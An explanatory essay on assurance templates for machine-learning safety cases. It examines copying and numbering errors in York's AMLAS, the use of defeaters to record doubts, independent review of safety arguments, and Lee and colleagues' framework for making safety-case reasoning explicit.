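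Attempts to calculate confidence in an argument have a similar weakness. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. According to the paper, supporters rarely test these techniques with controlled experiments or historical studies, and instead usually present an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer. This is a poor test, because a method that always returned "90% confident" would pass it for most well-run projects.

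### How errors in a template spread

A mistake in a template can affect every team that uses it. The published versions of AMLAS contain several such mistakes, most of them clerical.

The clearest mistake is in version 1's instructions for completing the deployment argument (Activity 17), which list the verification pattern, [BB], among the inputs and the verification argument, [CC], as the output. The same text appears in Activity 14, where it is correct. Both passages are missing a space after "[Z]", so someone probably copied the text and forgot to change it.

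A team that followed Activity 17 literally would produce a second verification argument and no deployment argument. Most teams would notice the error, because the stage's heading, diagram and list of outputs are all correct, but software that generates arguments from the instructions might reproduce it. The copy of version 1 by Hawkins and colleagues on York's website has the same error, while the 2025 journal version describes the step correctly. It is unclear whether version 1.1, which the AMLAS Tool follows, corrected it, so a team using that version should compare Activity 17 with the stage's list of inputs and outputs.

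Other slips in version 1 seem to be left over from an earlier draft. In places, the text refers to model development as Stage 3, verification as Stage 4 and testing of the integrated component as Stage 5, and each number is one too low. York's 2020 process had five stages and no scoping stage, so these references were probably correct until York added scoping as the first stage.

The misnumbered claims in the 2025 data diagram could cause more confusion, because the requirements pattern already uses the numbers G2.2 and G2.3:

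| Number | In the requirements pattern | In the 2025 data diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G2.2 | The model satisfies the ML safety requirements | The data requirements are sufficient |
| G2.3 | The ML safety requirements are valid | The data satisfies the data requirements |

Suppose a reviewer reports that G2.3 lacks evidence, meaning that nobody has shown the ML safety requirements to be valid. The data team sees the comment, attaches its data validation results and marks the problem as solved. There is still no evidence that the requirements are valid, but the problem is no longer on the reviewer's list. Software that uses the number to decide where to attach a new branch could also attach it to the wrong claim.

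Teams can also copy numbers from worked examples into their own safety arguments. In version 1, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian detector might need an accuracy of at least 0.93, and that its boxes should be no more than 10% larger than the smallest box that fits. These figures come from a study of pedestrian crossings. SMIRK also allows 7% of pedestrians to be missed and has a 10% limit on the size of labelled boxes. The figures may suit both systems, but each system needs its own justification for them, because the consequences of an error depend on the speed and the road. The stop-sign example's limit on mean average precision has faults, and a team that copied the limit would repeat them.

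Guidance based on AMLAS can pass errors on to more teams. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* links its advice to specific AMLAS stages and patterns where it can. This helps manufacturers, but if York changes a pattern, as it did for deployment in 2025, somebody has to check every link. York could make this easier by publishing a list of corrections for each version. The main AMLAS page from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy does not have one.

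### Recording reasons for doubt

One remedy is to require teams to record defeaters, the specific reasons to doubt parts of their argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a report from the consultancy Adelard, offers generic templates for this. They are meant to help people strengthen, review and adapt the report's other templates, which cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, a machine-learning sensor and changes to the system over time.

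A defeater can attack a claim, the evidence for it or the inference between them. For the stop-sign detector's fog requirement, a team might record these:

| Target | Reason for doubt | What the team could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim that the detector finds 95% of signs in fog | A test driver saw it miss four signs in one foggy morning | Investigate the four misses and test more signs in similar fog |
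| The test results | The labellers may have overlooked signs that they could barely see | Check the labels against a map of stop signs |
| The inference from the test to the road | All the foggy images come from one valley | Collect images elsewhere, or limit where the car uses the detector |

For each defeater, the team should show that the doubt is unfounded, change the argument, or explain why it can accept the remaining doubt. The affected claim should stay open until the team does one of these. The AMLAS patterns mostly have no place for failed tests and awkward observations, and this process adds one to the safety case.

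Defeaters also make some kinds of mechanical filling easier to detect. If J5.1 contains only praise for testing, it is hard to write a specific doubt about it, and that difficulty is a warning sign. A list of defeaters is less useful for finding a hazard that the template leaves out, unless someone also looks for reasons to doubt that the list of hazards is complete.

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 also makes the search for defeaters part of building a safety case, so the team looks for problems while they are still easy to fix. But a team can fill in defeaters mechanically too, by listing only doubts it has already answered. A standard checklist would encourage this, and Jarzębowicz and Wardziński's reviewer did better without one. Teams should therefore record who raised each doubt, and at least some doubts should come from people outside the project.

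### Independent review

Version 1 of AMLAS requires verification to be sufficiently independent of development, but none of its 17 activities is an independent review of the completed argument. The verification team can show that a test ran properly without considering whether it was the right test. After building their own AMLAS safety case, Odu and colleagues suggested adding an explicit review phase.

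The Nimrod Review shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough. Reviewers also need enough time to read the evidence behind the diagram and the authority to delay approval. They should choose some of the evidence themselves, because a team will tend to show them its best work.

A company can measure how well its reviewers find faults by planting some. Suppose a manager secretly adds ten faults to a copy of a safety case, and the reviewers find six of them, along with nine genuine faults. If the planted faults were as hard to find as the genuine ones, the reviewers found about 60% of the genuine ones too, so the safety case had about 15 genuine faults, of which about six remain. This estimate is more informative than a signature on a review form, but it is rough, since people tend to plant obvious faults, such as a wrong version number, and the genuine faults that remain may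 be more subtle.

Lee and colleagues propose a more formal arrangement, in which a government body or accredited third party uses a "validator" to check each safety case. The checks would cover whether the case is complete, consistent and aligned with the relevant standards, whether the evidence is authentic, and whether safety measures remain effective over time. Most of these checks would not detect a template that was filled in mechanically, because a complete and consistent argument that cites genuine documents can still depend on a weak inference. Checking whether the safety measures work would be more useful, but it requires people who understand the system. A separate registry would store the approved cases so that oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes. It could also help them find every case that relied on a faulty template.

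### Judging and improving templates

Patterns themselves need review before teams start using them. Kelly and McDermid already wanted every pattern to include a description of when not to apply it. The problems in AMLAS suggest some further questions:

| Question | Answer for AMLAS |
| --- | --- |
| Does it explain where teams should not use it? | Partly, as it gives general limits on the kind of machine learning but no exclusions for each pattern |
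| Does it leave room for concerns its authors did not foresee? | Yes in version 1, which lets teams add other types of requirement and verification |
| Does it ask for evidence against each claim? | Rarely, as most slots are for evidence in support |
| Does every claim have its own number? | Not in the 2025 diagrams |
| Do its own worked examples follow its advice? | Not always, as the stop-sign example relies on one combined score |

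In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published a framework intended to make the reasoning in safety cases more explicit. They focus mainly on generative AI and other systems whose abilities developers discover after training. They argue that earlier templates cover too few kinds of claim, argument and evidence, and that inconsistent terms make safety cases hard to compare. For example, two teams may use "robustness claim" to mean quite different things.

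Their framework has three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence, and links them to kinds of reasoning such as deduction, statistical inference and analogy. For the stop-sign detector, a proof about fog is deductive, a test on 124 signs is statistical, and using German images to predict performance in Britain is partly an analogy. Each kind of reasoning has its own weaknesses, so a reviewer should ask whether the assumptions of the proof hold, whether the signs are a random sample, and whether German and British roads are similar enough.

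This could make it harder to cite a document without explaining its relevance, because the author has to identify how the evidence should support the claim. The framework also includes patterns for four situations that AMLAS mostly does not address: testing that discovers new abilities, comparing risk with an existing system when there is no agreed correct answer, repeated updates, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold. A team with a rented AI model would probably find these patterns more useful than the AMLAS data pattern.

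The categories will not stop teams from filling in templates mechanically. A team can label an argument "comparative" without choosing a sensible system to compare it with. The categories also overlap by design, so two reviewers might classify the same argument differently. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that evaluates government tenders. Like the AMLAS examples, a single case study can show how to use a template but provides little evidence about whether the template leads to better decisions.

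### What AMLAS already requires

AMLAS contains a good deal of advice that, if teams followed it, would prevent mechanical filling, such as citing a document without explaining it. Hawkins and colleagues want the requirements and verification arguments to explain trade-offs, assumptions and uncertainties explicitly. The verification log must include the reason for each test, and the team must report the results in terms meaningful to a safety engineer. The evidence must also show how well the tests cover the relevant conditions and their combinations.

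The diagrams leave out much of this. For example, the verification pattern has no box specifically for coverage of combinations, so a team working mainly from the diagram could miss that requirement. In Version 1, instructions with the word "shall" are mandatory, while notes only clarify. The warning against relying too much on a single measure is in a note, so a team could ignore it, as the 2025 stop-sign example largely does, and still follow every mandatory instruction.

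York could improve the patterns without making them much larger by rewording the placeholder for J5.1 to prompt teams to explain why the chosen method is enough, what it does not cover, and what result would show that the requirement has not been met. A team could still give poor explanations, but it could no longer complete the box by deleting a couple of words.

Some slots are hard to fill well because nobody yet has a general answer. Paterson and colleagues list three questions that remain open, and each affects a particular part of the argument:

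| Open question | Where a team has to answer it |
| --- | --- |
| How to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements | G2.3 and J2.1, on whether the requirements on the model are valid |
| How to justify the desired properties of data in terms of safety | G3.2 and J3.1, on whether the data requirements are sufficient |
| How to monitor whether requirements and evidence remain valid in use | G6.4, on managing violated assumptions |

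In J3.1, every team has to explain why relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance are the right types of data requirement for its component. If the people who designed the method have not settled on a general justification, many teams will be tempted to write only that AMLAS recommends the four properties. An honest answer would give the reasons that apply to the component, state what remains uncertain, and leave the claim open if the uncertainty could affect safety.

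Paterson and colleagues are evaluating AMLAS with further case studies, which they expect to provide qualitative insights into whether it is feasible and produces a clear safety case. Clarity matters because reviewers can't challenge reasoning they can't follow. But a template filled in mechanically can also be clear, so the studies would also need to record how many false claims went undetected.
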